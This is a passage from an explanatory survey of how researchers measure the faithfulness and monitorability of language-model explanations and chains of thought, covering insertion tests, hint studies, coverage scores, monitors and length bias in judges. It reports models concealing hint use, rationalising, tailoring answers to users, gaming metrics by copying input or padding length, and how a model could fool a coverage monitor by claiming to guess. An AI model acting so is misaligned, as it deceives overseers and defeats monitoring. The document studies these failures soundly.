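The same study proposed F-AUROC, which compares two rates: the hit rate, a / (a + b), and the false-alarm rate, c / (c + d). The hit rate is the counterfactual test under another name. Researchers ask the model for explanations at several levels of detail and plot each level as a point, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical. They add the corners (0,0), (1,1) and (1,0), stretch a boundary around all the points, and take the area inside. The result lies between 0.5 and 1. With a single level of detail, and more hits than false alarms, it reduces to

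F-AUROC = ½ × (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)

### One hundred insertions

Imagine that researchers insert 100 words, one at a time, and that 10 of them change the model's answer. One set of explanations mentions 7 of these 10 and 9 of the other 90. The counterfactual test gives 7/10, or 0.70. For phi-CCT, a = 7, b = 3, c = 9 and d = 81:

phi-CCT = (7 × 81 − 3 × 9) / √(10 × 90 × 16 × 84) = 540 / 1,100 = 0.49

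The hit rate is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 9/90, or 0.10, so F-AUROC is ½ × 1.60, or 0.80. The table compares these explanations, labelled "Moderate", with shorter and longer ones.

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned (of 10) | Other words mentioned (of 90) | Counterfactual test | phi-CCT | F-AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Terse | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
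| Moderate | 7 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Wordy | 10 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Copy of the whole input | 10 | 90 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.50 |

The counterfactual test can't distinguish the wordy explanations from the copies. F-AUROC gives the copies its lowest possible score. Their F1 would also be low, at 0.18, the same as for the loan explanation that listed every field on the form.

But phi-CCT has a preference of its own. It ranks the terse explanations first, even though they omit most of the words that changed the answer. This happens because influential words are rare here. If k is the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

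phi-CCT = √k × (H − F) / √((kH + F)(k(1 − H) + 1 − F))

In the table, k is 10/90. If half of the insertions had changed the answer, k would be 1. The same hit and false-alarm rates would then give 0.50 for the terse explanations, 0.61 for the moderate ones and 0.65 for the wordy ones. The ranking would reverse, although the explanations would be no better or worse. F-AUROC would stay the same because its formula doesn't include k.

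F-AUROC also rewards adjusting the level of detail. If one model produced the terse, moderate and wordy explanations in response to three different prompts, the area around all three points would be 0.91, higher than for any one point alone.

### What "gameable" means

Siegel and colleagues also turned the complaint about copying into a definition. Call a metric α-gameable if some model could score at least α on it, given unlimited data, while its mentions were statistically independent of which words were influential. Knowing that such an explanation mentions a word would tell the reader nothing about whether the word mattered. They proved four theorems:

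- The counterfactual test is 1-gameable on every dataset, so an uninformative explanation can get full marks. The proof uses a model that answers at random and repeats its input.
- The CCT is at most 0-gameable, so uninformative explanations average zero in the long run.
- The same is true of phi-CCT.
- F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable. Since 0.5 is also its minimum, no stronger guarantee is possible.

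The two results about correlation have a small gap. Their proofs divide by the variation in mentions, which is zero when the explanations mention every word, the trick that prompted the results. The formula then gives 0/0, as it does when the explanations mention nothing. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) treats the correlation as zero in both cases, which is a sensible convention but doesn't follow from the formula alone.

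The convention also fits the case where explanations mention almost every inserted word. Suppose they mention 99 of the 100 and omit one at random. The omitted word is harmless nine times in ten, which gives a phi-CCT of 0.03, and influential one time in ten, which gives −0.30. The average phi-CCT is exactly zero.

### Asking 75 models to be brief or thorough

The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues applied these scores to 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Developers had trained 34 of them only to continue text and had instruction-tuned the other 41, which means also training them to follow instructions. The researchers used the same three datasets as in 2024 and inserted 20,000 adjectives and adverbs into each, after discarding the 95% of candidates that a language model found least natural. They gave each instruction-tuned model 20 kinds of prompt,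 which varied in whether the model explained before or after answering, whether it was first shown human-written explanations, and how long its explanation should be. The length instructions ranged from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and one setting gave no length instruction.

Across all the settings, phi-CCT, which uses a yes-or-no measure of influence, accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 9%. A researcher without access to a model's probabilities can therefore use phi-CCT in place of the CCT, but the counterfactual test is a poor substitute for either.

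As the formula predicts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored higher on both correlational tests when the prompt asked for concise explanations than when it asked for comprehensive ones. This is probably because influential words were rare, so each false alarm lowered the score more than each omission did, rather than because brevity makes a model more honest about its reasons. On ComVE, only 1.4% of the insertions changed this model's answer. At that rate, the moderate explanations in the table would get a phi-CCT of 0.23 instead of 0.49, with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

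Many of the differences between models with and without instruction tuning also came from how detailed their explanations were, not from how well they identified the words that mattered. Models without instruction tuning imitate the human-written explanations in their prompts, which are longer than instruction-tuned models' explanations on ECQA and shorter on the other two datasets. These models therefore mentioned more words on ECQA, both influential and uninfluential, and fewer on the other two.

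Model size made a difference that explanation length can't account for. Larger Qwen 2.5 models could achieve more hits at the same rate of false alarms. Within each model family, larger models also had higher F-AUROC. All the metrics rose with a model's accuracy on the tasks, F-AUROC most consistently. Explaining before answering brought no clear improvement.

The researchers caution that the trend may not show that models have insight into their own decisions. On common-sense questions, a competent model may solve a problem much as a person would, and it has also learned to write explanations that people find plausible. Its explanation can then match its actual reasoning without any such insight. The trend might not continue where a model's real reason is one that people would object to, such as an applicant's race, because training for plausibility would push the explanation away from it.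 The largest models tested are also well behind today's.

### Mentions, reasons and guesses

The tests on text insert one adjective or adverb at a time, which is an odd substitute for real reasons, such as the loan applicant's debts, that can take several sentences to describe. The tests also handle redundant reasons badly. If a text already contains enough evidence for an answer, adding equally good evidence won't change the answer, so the tests wrongly flag an explanation that mentions the addition. When an insertion does change the answer, it may do so indirectly, for instance by drawing the model's focus to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues thought such cases would be rare, but left the question to later work.

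Checking whether an explanation mentions a word is also cruder than checking whether it gives the word as a reason. Siegel and colleagues look for the inserted word or another form of it, such as a plural. A synonym doesn't count, but "the word 'greyish' is irrelevant to my answer" would. They tried using language models to make finer judgments, but early results suggested that this could introduce other errors. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to pick which of two sentences violates common sense. It switched its choice to "Rocks sink when placed in water" after the researchers inserted "mutely" before "sink". It explained that "mutely" was "not relevant to the physical behavior of rocks" and made no sense in context. Because the task was to find the sentence that makes no sense, the explanation arguably gives the word as its reason, but a checker that scans for dismissals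 might count it as denying the word's influence.

The image study used a language model to judge whether an explanation mentioned an object. People checked 141 examples and found that judgment correct in 92% of them. The explanations sometimes omitted an object whose removal had changed the tested model's probabilities a lot, and mentioned one whose removal had hardly changed them.

The theorems rule out only one kind of empty explanation, in which mentions are unrelated to influence, so they don't settle whether the correlational scores measure faithfulness. Someone who had never seen Qwen could guess that "exultantly" matters in a story about keeping quiet, and an explanation built from such guesses would get a positive correlation. Siegel and colleagues add that a model could do well by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, or by listing words without saying how they relate to the answer.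 Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many tests of this family measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they describe its workings. Only a trial on explanations of known faithfulness can show how well a metric works, and some faithfulness metrics have done little better than chance in such trials.

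Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on one of these scores. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential word or omitted a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. They made sure that half of the insertions in the data were influential. Without that step, a model that never mentioned any of the inserted words would have received 90% of the possible reward in the example of 100 insertions.

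Phi-CCT on random words rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The researchers looked for signs of cheating and found no significant rise in copying from the prompt. But the explanations got shorter, especially when they didn't mention the inserted word, and the researchers acknowledge that a human overseer might miss the lost context.

A bigger doubt is that the researchers labelled the influential words only once, before training, although training can change a model's answers as well as its explanations. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the answers shifting towards the old labels, which would mean that the model's decisions had changed to match its explanations.

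*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the study in which other models predicted a model's behavior, avoids counting mentions altogether. It scores explanations by the following difference:

simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

The predictors see the original question and the model's answer in both conditions, so an explanation that only repeats the question gives them no new information and should not raise the score. The test also doesn't require anyone to choose a word to insert, but the score does depend on which related questions the researchers ask and how capable the predictors are.

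### Letting the model edit the input

Researchers can also ask a model to edit its input in a way that would change its answer, rather than inserting words themselves. Such an edit is called a counterfactual self-explanation. In an example from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), Llama 2 70B rejects a candidate for a software job. Asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it say yes, the model replaces a biology degree on the résumé with one in computer science. The researchers then show it the edited résumé in a new session, so that the earlier request can't influence its answer. The model says yes, so they count the explanation as faithful.

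A model can also pass this check by changing the whole text. Replacing an entire negative film review with "I loved it" would almost certainly change the model's answer, but it wouldn't show which words in the original had mattered. Madsen and colleagues note the same problem in a related test, where the model blacks out the words it needs and passes if it can no longer answer. A model could black out the whole paragraph and still count as faithful, though they didn't see any model do this.

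In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate measures for whether the edit changes the answer, how much of the original text it preserves, and where it falls. They measure where it falls by computing the share of the edits that touch passages human annotators had marked as evidence. They chose precision over recall because recall would reward broader edits. Like the *ERASER* scores that use human annotations, though, this share is closer to a measure of plausibility.

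They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on e-SNLI. Size mattered a great deal for whether the edits worked:

| Task and family | Smallest model: edits that changed its answer | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, Llama (1B to 70B) | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews, Qwen (1.5B to 72B) | 12% | 87% |
| e-SNLI, Llama | 20% | 89% |
| e-SNLI, Qwen | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size came with a rise of about 12 percentage points, while the edits stayed mostly close to the original text, so the larger models weren't succeeding by rewriting everything. But they may have succeeded without using any knowledge of themselves. A model that classifies reviews as people do, and can identify the words people find negative, can change its own classification by replacing "dull" with "engaging". Madsen and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility and were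 willing to call such explanations faithful.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model list the words behind its answer before editing them. Of the three prompts they compared, this one produced the edits closest to the original text and the edits that best matched human evidence, in 15 of 20 settings each. They conclude that it made the explanations less faithful, but their detailed results are more mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose in 11 settings and fell in 9, including both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. With Qwen2.5-72B on film reviews, the share of edits that touched human-marked evidence rose from 54% to 60%, while the share that changed the model's answer fell from 94% to 83%.

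## Is a longer chain of thought a more faithful one?

The self-explanations in the tests above are often only a sentence or two long, while a chain of thought can run to thousands of words, which leaves far more room to state the real reasons for an answer. On a hard problem the model may have to state them, because it can't reach the answer without writing out its working. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to think at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

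But a model can also use the extra length to rationalize, or argue for an answer that it reached in some other way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research on "performative" chains, in which a model keeps writing long after its answer is settled. Such a chain may look thorough, and a reader can't easily tell which parts came too late to affect the answer.

### What models admit about hints

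*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. If the hint made a model switch to that option, a faithful chain should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reused the same six types of hint, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains disclosed its use of the hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

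Even if unfaithful chains tend to be longer, length may not be the cause. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, point out that a model's longest chains tend to come from its hardest attempts. In one small Qwen3 model, longer chains tended to have less accurate answers (a correlation of −0.25), but the correlation disappeared when they compared short and long chains that followed the same plan. They measured accuracy, not faithfulness, but the same confound could affect the hint test. If models write more on hard questions and are also less likely to admit using a hint on them, unfaithful chains will be longer even if length itself has no effect.

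Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose full reasoning anyone can read, on 498 questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and another claimed that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the chains admitted this in 69.7% of them. These are the results for the three models with the shortest chains and the three with the longest:

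| Model | Median length of reasoning (tokens) | Hint use admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 827 | 73.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,888 | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |

The first three models average 66% and the last three 69%, although the last three write more than three times as much. These averages compare different models, so they don't test the finding that a given model's unfaithful chains are longer than its faithful ones.

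How often models admit using hints depends heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 admitted using 74.8% of hints in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a wider range of statements as admissions. A second way of grading the same chains raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate also varied by type of hint. Models admitted using the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but only 35.5% when the hint was that they had given the same answer before.

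Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Companies often withhold the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI returned only summaries of the reasoning, and that some Claude models omitted it by default.

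### Making the same model write more

A better way to test the effect of length is to make one model write more and see whether it discloses more of its reasons. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using models with adjustable reasoning effort. They asked the models for opinions on questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and put cues to the user's own views either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as the user's emails.

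They counted an admission only if the chain stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's views. Mentioning those views wasn't enough. Their main measure was

unverbalized adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers whose chain admits it)

Going from medium to high effort made GPT-OSS-120B's chains about six times as long, and unverbalized adoption fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of cue. The answers followed the cues about as often as before, but more of the chains included an acknowledgment of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change, and Inkling improved on only one of the four types of cue. But their chains grew much less, by a factor of at most 1.5 for DeepSeek and 2.7 for Inkling, so a larger increase in length might have helped.

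The GPT-OSS result is the best evidence here that longer chains are more faithful, but a longer text also gives the judge more places to find something that looks like an admission. Gema and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra admissions were substantive or formulaic. Their measure also doesn't penalize false admissions, so a model that began every chain with a statement that it would tailor its answer would get a perfect score, much as a model can pass the counterfactual word test by copying out its input.

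Cutting a chain down can also make it less faithful. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate faithfulness from efficiency. If a model really follows a detour that contributes nothing to its answer, a chain that includes the detour is faithful but inefficient. A chain is efficient but unfaithful if every step leads towards the answer but the model relies on something missing from the steps. Neither property was consistently linked to correct answers.

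### Monitorability, and a score that combines it with faithfulness

Many people read chains of thought to catch misbehavior, which may not require a complete account of the computation. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor, either a person or another model, can predict a chosen property of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends on the reader, so the same chain can be monitorable for an expert but not for a novice.

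In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that combines faithfulness, tested with hints, and verbosity. They use "verbosity" to mean coverage, or whether the chain states every factor needed for the task, rather than length. Measuring coverage fills a gap because, as Young summarizes their results, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

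A combined score hides which of the two is missing. Suppose we simply average them:

| Model | Faithfulness | Verbosity | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

Model A's explanations usually mention what influenced its answer but omit most of its working. Model C's cover the problem thoroughly but usually omit what influenced its answer, which makes them the worst of the three for finding bias. Multiplying the two numbers would put B first at 0.36, but A and C would still tie at 0.27, so anyone using the combined score also needs to see the two separate numbers.

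Researchers can also measure monitors directly. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a score that Guan and colleagues introduced, which multiplies a monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) by its specificity (the share of other cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0, whereas averaging the two would give it 0.5.

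### A coverage scale from 0 to 4

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides a prompt that a language model can use to score a chain of thought's coverage. The score reflects whether a person with the user's level of expertise could follow the chain to the model's answer without supplying any non-trivial step.

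| Score | What the chain contains |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None of the necessary reasoning |
| 1 | Just a few of the relevant ideas and steps |
| 2 | Some of them, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Most of them |
| 4 | All of them |

One of their examples asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A chain gets a 2 for coverage if it mentions only that the model must compute the square root of 25, a 3 if it shows all the arithmetic but leaves out the Pythagorean theorem, and a 4 if it includes both. A separate legibility score records whether the user can read the chain, so complete reasoning in German gets a 4 for coverage and a 0 for legibility if the question was in English.

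Emmons and colleagues checked that the scores fell when they removed paragraphs or important steps. They then scored five models on difficult problems. Average coverage ranged from 95.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If the judge applied the scale properly, a high score means that the chain contains enough reasoning to get from the question to the answer. It doesn't mean that the model used that reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues say that they aren't measuring faithfulness. Claude's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 would fit the description of a 4, although the scale is meant for problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

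A high score also doesn't mean that the chain agrees with the answer. In another version of the triangle example, the model correctly derives 5 in its chain, rejects it in favor of 2.92 because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles", and then answers 5 anyway. The chain gets a 4 because it contains the necessary reasoning. The scale penalizes surplus text only when there is so much that the judge can't find the reasoning. A chain also gets a 4 if the model writes that it guessed at random on a multiple-choice question. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit this by solving the problem silently and claiming to have guessed. They don't claim that the score can catch a model trying to evade monitoring, and they advise against using it in training.

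The scale applies only to chains that end in a correct answer, which helps explain how DeepSeek-R1 could score 98% for coverage and do much worse on hints. In Young's test the hint always pointed to a wrong answer, so the coverage score would exclude every chain that followed the hint.

### When a monitor fails, and when it succeeds too easily

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one property is often taken as evidence for the other, and they give two case studies.

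In the first, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Li and colleagues suppressed a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. The step in which the model identified a flaw disappeared from 13 of the 27 chains that had contained it. This is some evidence that the stated step was connected to the real computation, though the difference in verdicts was borderline (p = 0.051).

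Li and colleagues then asked three language models to judge whether each analysis was correct. The judges saw the code, the chain, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, DeepSeek argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The judges accepted this argument, but it was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. A more faithful chain wouldn't have helped the judges, since they already had the information they needed. Li and colleagues accept that stronger judges might have done better, and checking a technical argument is probably harder than noticing that a model has written down a plan to cheat.

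In the second case study, which also used hints, GPT-5.4 had to identify the cases in which a supposed expert's endorsement had changed DeepSeek-14B's answer. It classified all 22 cases correctly. But it had also been told the correct answers, and the changed answers were exactly the wrong ones, so it could have done equally well by marking every wrong answer as changed, without reading the chains. Li and colleagues also ran seven tests in which they copied internal activity from a run without the hint into a run with it, to see where in the model the hint took effect, but they found no compact site. That leaves the chains' faithfulness unverified rather than disproved, even though 73% of the chains in the selected set mentioned the expert.

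A monitor's success therefore counts in favor of the chain only if the monitor does worse without it. Gema and colleagues tested this by measuring how often GPT-5.6-Luna gave a higher suspicion score to an answer tailored to the user's views than to one that wasn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and with the chain the model scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The chain added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool.

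### Does a chain have to name every influence?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts incompleteness as unfaithfulness. They argue that a written account of a huge computation has to leave things out, so a chain can omit the hint and still reflect much of the model's reasoning.

To test this, they took chains a model had written after seeing a hint, none of which mentioned the hint. They gave the model each chain with the original question but without the hint. The chain alone still shifted the model towards the hinted answer, so the text carried part of the hint's effect and wasn't just an afterthought. But a person reading it would not learn about the hint.

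They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. They take the rise as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, but any chance above zero rises with more attempts. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent chains would have an 89% chance of including at least one mention, and someone who read a single chain would still miss it 87% of the time. For two subtler kinds of hint, extra chains made little difference in the smaller models. Their judge was poor at recognizing mentions, with 36% precision and 31% recall. However, other parts of their analysis held up when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

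In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) agree that a chain of thought shouldn't report everything, since that would mean transcribing the whole computation. They ask only that it name the key factors. To estimate how often a fact about the patient mattered, they compared how often a model reached the right diagnosis with and without it. If the model was right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers with the fact (10/50) depended on it.

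They applied this to difficult diagnoses that the model almost never got right without a chain of thought, so the chain couldn't be a rationalization of an answer it already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, but the chains almost never included this. A model may need to write out one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and then use another factor without writing about it. A chain that worked through every laboratory value could score 4 for coverage while omitting the patient's sex.

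## Do people and language-model judges rate longer explanations higher?

Deletion tests and inserted words work on some explanations, but people or language-model judges rate most of the longer ones. If raters like length for its own sake, a model can earn better ratings by writing more, whether or not the additions are true. Human preferences matter even when no human does the rating, because researchers usually validate a judge by checking that it agrees with people. If people favor length, a judge that also favors it will look more accurate.

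### Long explanations and confidence in wrong answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a language model's answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

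In the experiment on length, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. The model wrote the long ones without any length instruction, and the short ones used as few words as possible. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". With GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones and about 9 for the shortest. Different participants saw the same answer with explanations of different lengths, so any difference in confidence had to come from the explanation, not the answer.

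People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was long than when it was short, and more confident with a short explanation than with none. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none.

The long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants had a 54% chance of being more confident in the correct one with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, where guessing would give 50%. The Bayes factor of 0.23 favors no difference by about four to one. If the extra words had carried useful evidence, more confidence would have been reasonable, but people should also have become better at spotting the wrong answers.

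Most of the participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model. Experts might get more out of an explanation, long or short. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity, but it wrote in one short explanation that velocity "is conserved in collisions". A physicist would notice the mistake, since momentum is conserved, not velocity. The study measured belief in the answer, which isn't quite the same as a rating of the explanation.

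Stating uncertainty did help people judge the answers. The researchers varied the wording from "not sure" to "sure" independently of length, and people's confidence closely followed the wording. When the analysis kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the models' default explanations.

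### "The whole truth" and "nothing but the truth"

Extra length can also consist of real information about how a system works. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied this with a music recommender they had built, so they knew the real reasons for its recommendations. They called an explanation sound if each part of it was true of the system ("nothing but the truth") and complete if it described all of the system ("the whole truth"). When "correct" means faithful to the system, soundness is close to precision and completeness is close to coverage.

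The recommender found 15 listeners with tastes similar to the participant's, took artists those listeners played often, and used a vote among 100 decision trees to choose songs by tempo, loudness and other features. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree trained to imitate the vote, and the least sound showed a one-feature rule. To vary completeness, the researchers changed how many of the 15 listeners they showed, and whether they included the system's certainty and an overview of the whole process.

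Seventeen people listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had picked each one. Their understanding score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, rescaled to 0–10.

| Soundness | Completeness | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Three of the four best understanding scores, and high trust |
| Medium | Medium | Most understanding scores near the bottom |
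| High | Low | Understanding among the worst, with little perceived benefit for the effort |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding, but the three lowest trust scores |

Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People with highly complete explanations named more of the features the system used (an average of 5.5, against 4.3) and fewer it didn't use (4.6, against 6.3). Highly sound explanations left people with about twice as many questions and doubts, perhaps because the system's actual decision trees were hard to read.

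Participants could hardly distinguish soundness from completeness. The researchers asked them separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and the answers differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People who received complete but unsound explanations rated them as slightly more sound than complete. They did sense that something was wrong, and one complained that the explanations kept coming back to loudness, but they gave lower ratings on both questions. Asking people to rate accuracy and completeness separately may therefore measure one overall impression twice.

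These results are only suggestive, because each group had four or five people. The extra material in the complete explanations described the real recommender, so the results support telling people more true things about a system, not writing more words.

### Why a correlation with length proves little

The same ambiguity affects ratings of chatbot answers. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversation questions used to compare chatbots. In these comparisons, *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the length of a model's answers and how often they won, whether human experts or GPT-4 judged. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 usually wrote the longer answer and won, while Llama and Alpaca rarely wrote the longer one and usually lost.

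That doesn't show that either kind of judge is biased, because GPT-4 was also a much better model than Alpaca. If the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, a judge that makes no mistakes will choose the longer answer 70 times.

A judge biased toward longer answers can also show no correlation between length and preference. Suppose the longer answer is better in 40 of 100 pairs. The judge gets those 40 right but mistakenly picks the longer answer in 10 of the other 60. It then picks the longer and shorter answers 50 times each, even though all 10 of its mistakes favor the longer one.

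To separate length from content, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes an early test of this kind. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the new list before the original, so that each answer made the same points twice. Two of the three judges preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4, the third judge, preferred it in two. The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they weren't choosing at random.

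### Correcting for length by regression

Developers who rank chatbots can't pad every answer by hand, so some correct the scores for length afterwards. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this period, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer beats the baseline's, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The original designers didn't correct for length because the human annotators in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. But model builders could exploit the judge's preference more than this similarity suggested.

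Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of length differences)

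The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. φ, estimated separately for each model, measures how strongly length is associated with winning. The tanh function flattens out, so doubling an answer that is already long adds little. The researchers calculate the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and recomputing the probabilities.

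Suppose a model is somewhat worse than the baseline, with a model term of −0.5, and its answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If φ is 1 and we ignore the instruction term, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the model wins 57% of the time. Correcting for length by setting that term to zero lowers its win rate to 38%.

To test the correction, the researchers told models either to be concise or to answer "with as much detail as possible". These are some of the win rates, in percent:

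| Model | Concise prompt: original / corrected | Standard prompt: original / corrected | Detailed prompt: original / corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |

A single sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's original win rate by 41 points, but its length-corrected rate by only 10. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose corrected rate still rose by 12 points from the concise prompt to the detailed one. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

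The corrected ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real improvement was borderline (p = 0.07). Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't prove accuracy, because, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, its voters may respond to surface features instead of harder-to-check qualities such as factual accuracy.

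AlpacaEval's length correction depends on several assumptions. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always twice as long as the baseline's, there is no data on how it does at equal length, so its corrected win rate is an extrapolation. The paper suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers.

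Model builders could also try to exploit the correction by shortening the answers on which their model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and setting the length term to zero would remove them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

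A more basic limitation is that the regression doesn't identify why longer answers win. If an answer about chest pain is longer because it names another real cause, the regression can attribute some of the benefit of naming that cause to length. So although the correction makes the score harder to raise by writing more, the corrected score doesn't measure how much of the original advantage was bias.

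### Is it the length or the information?

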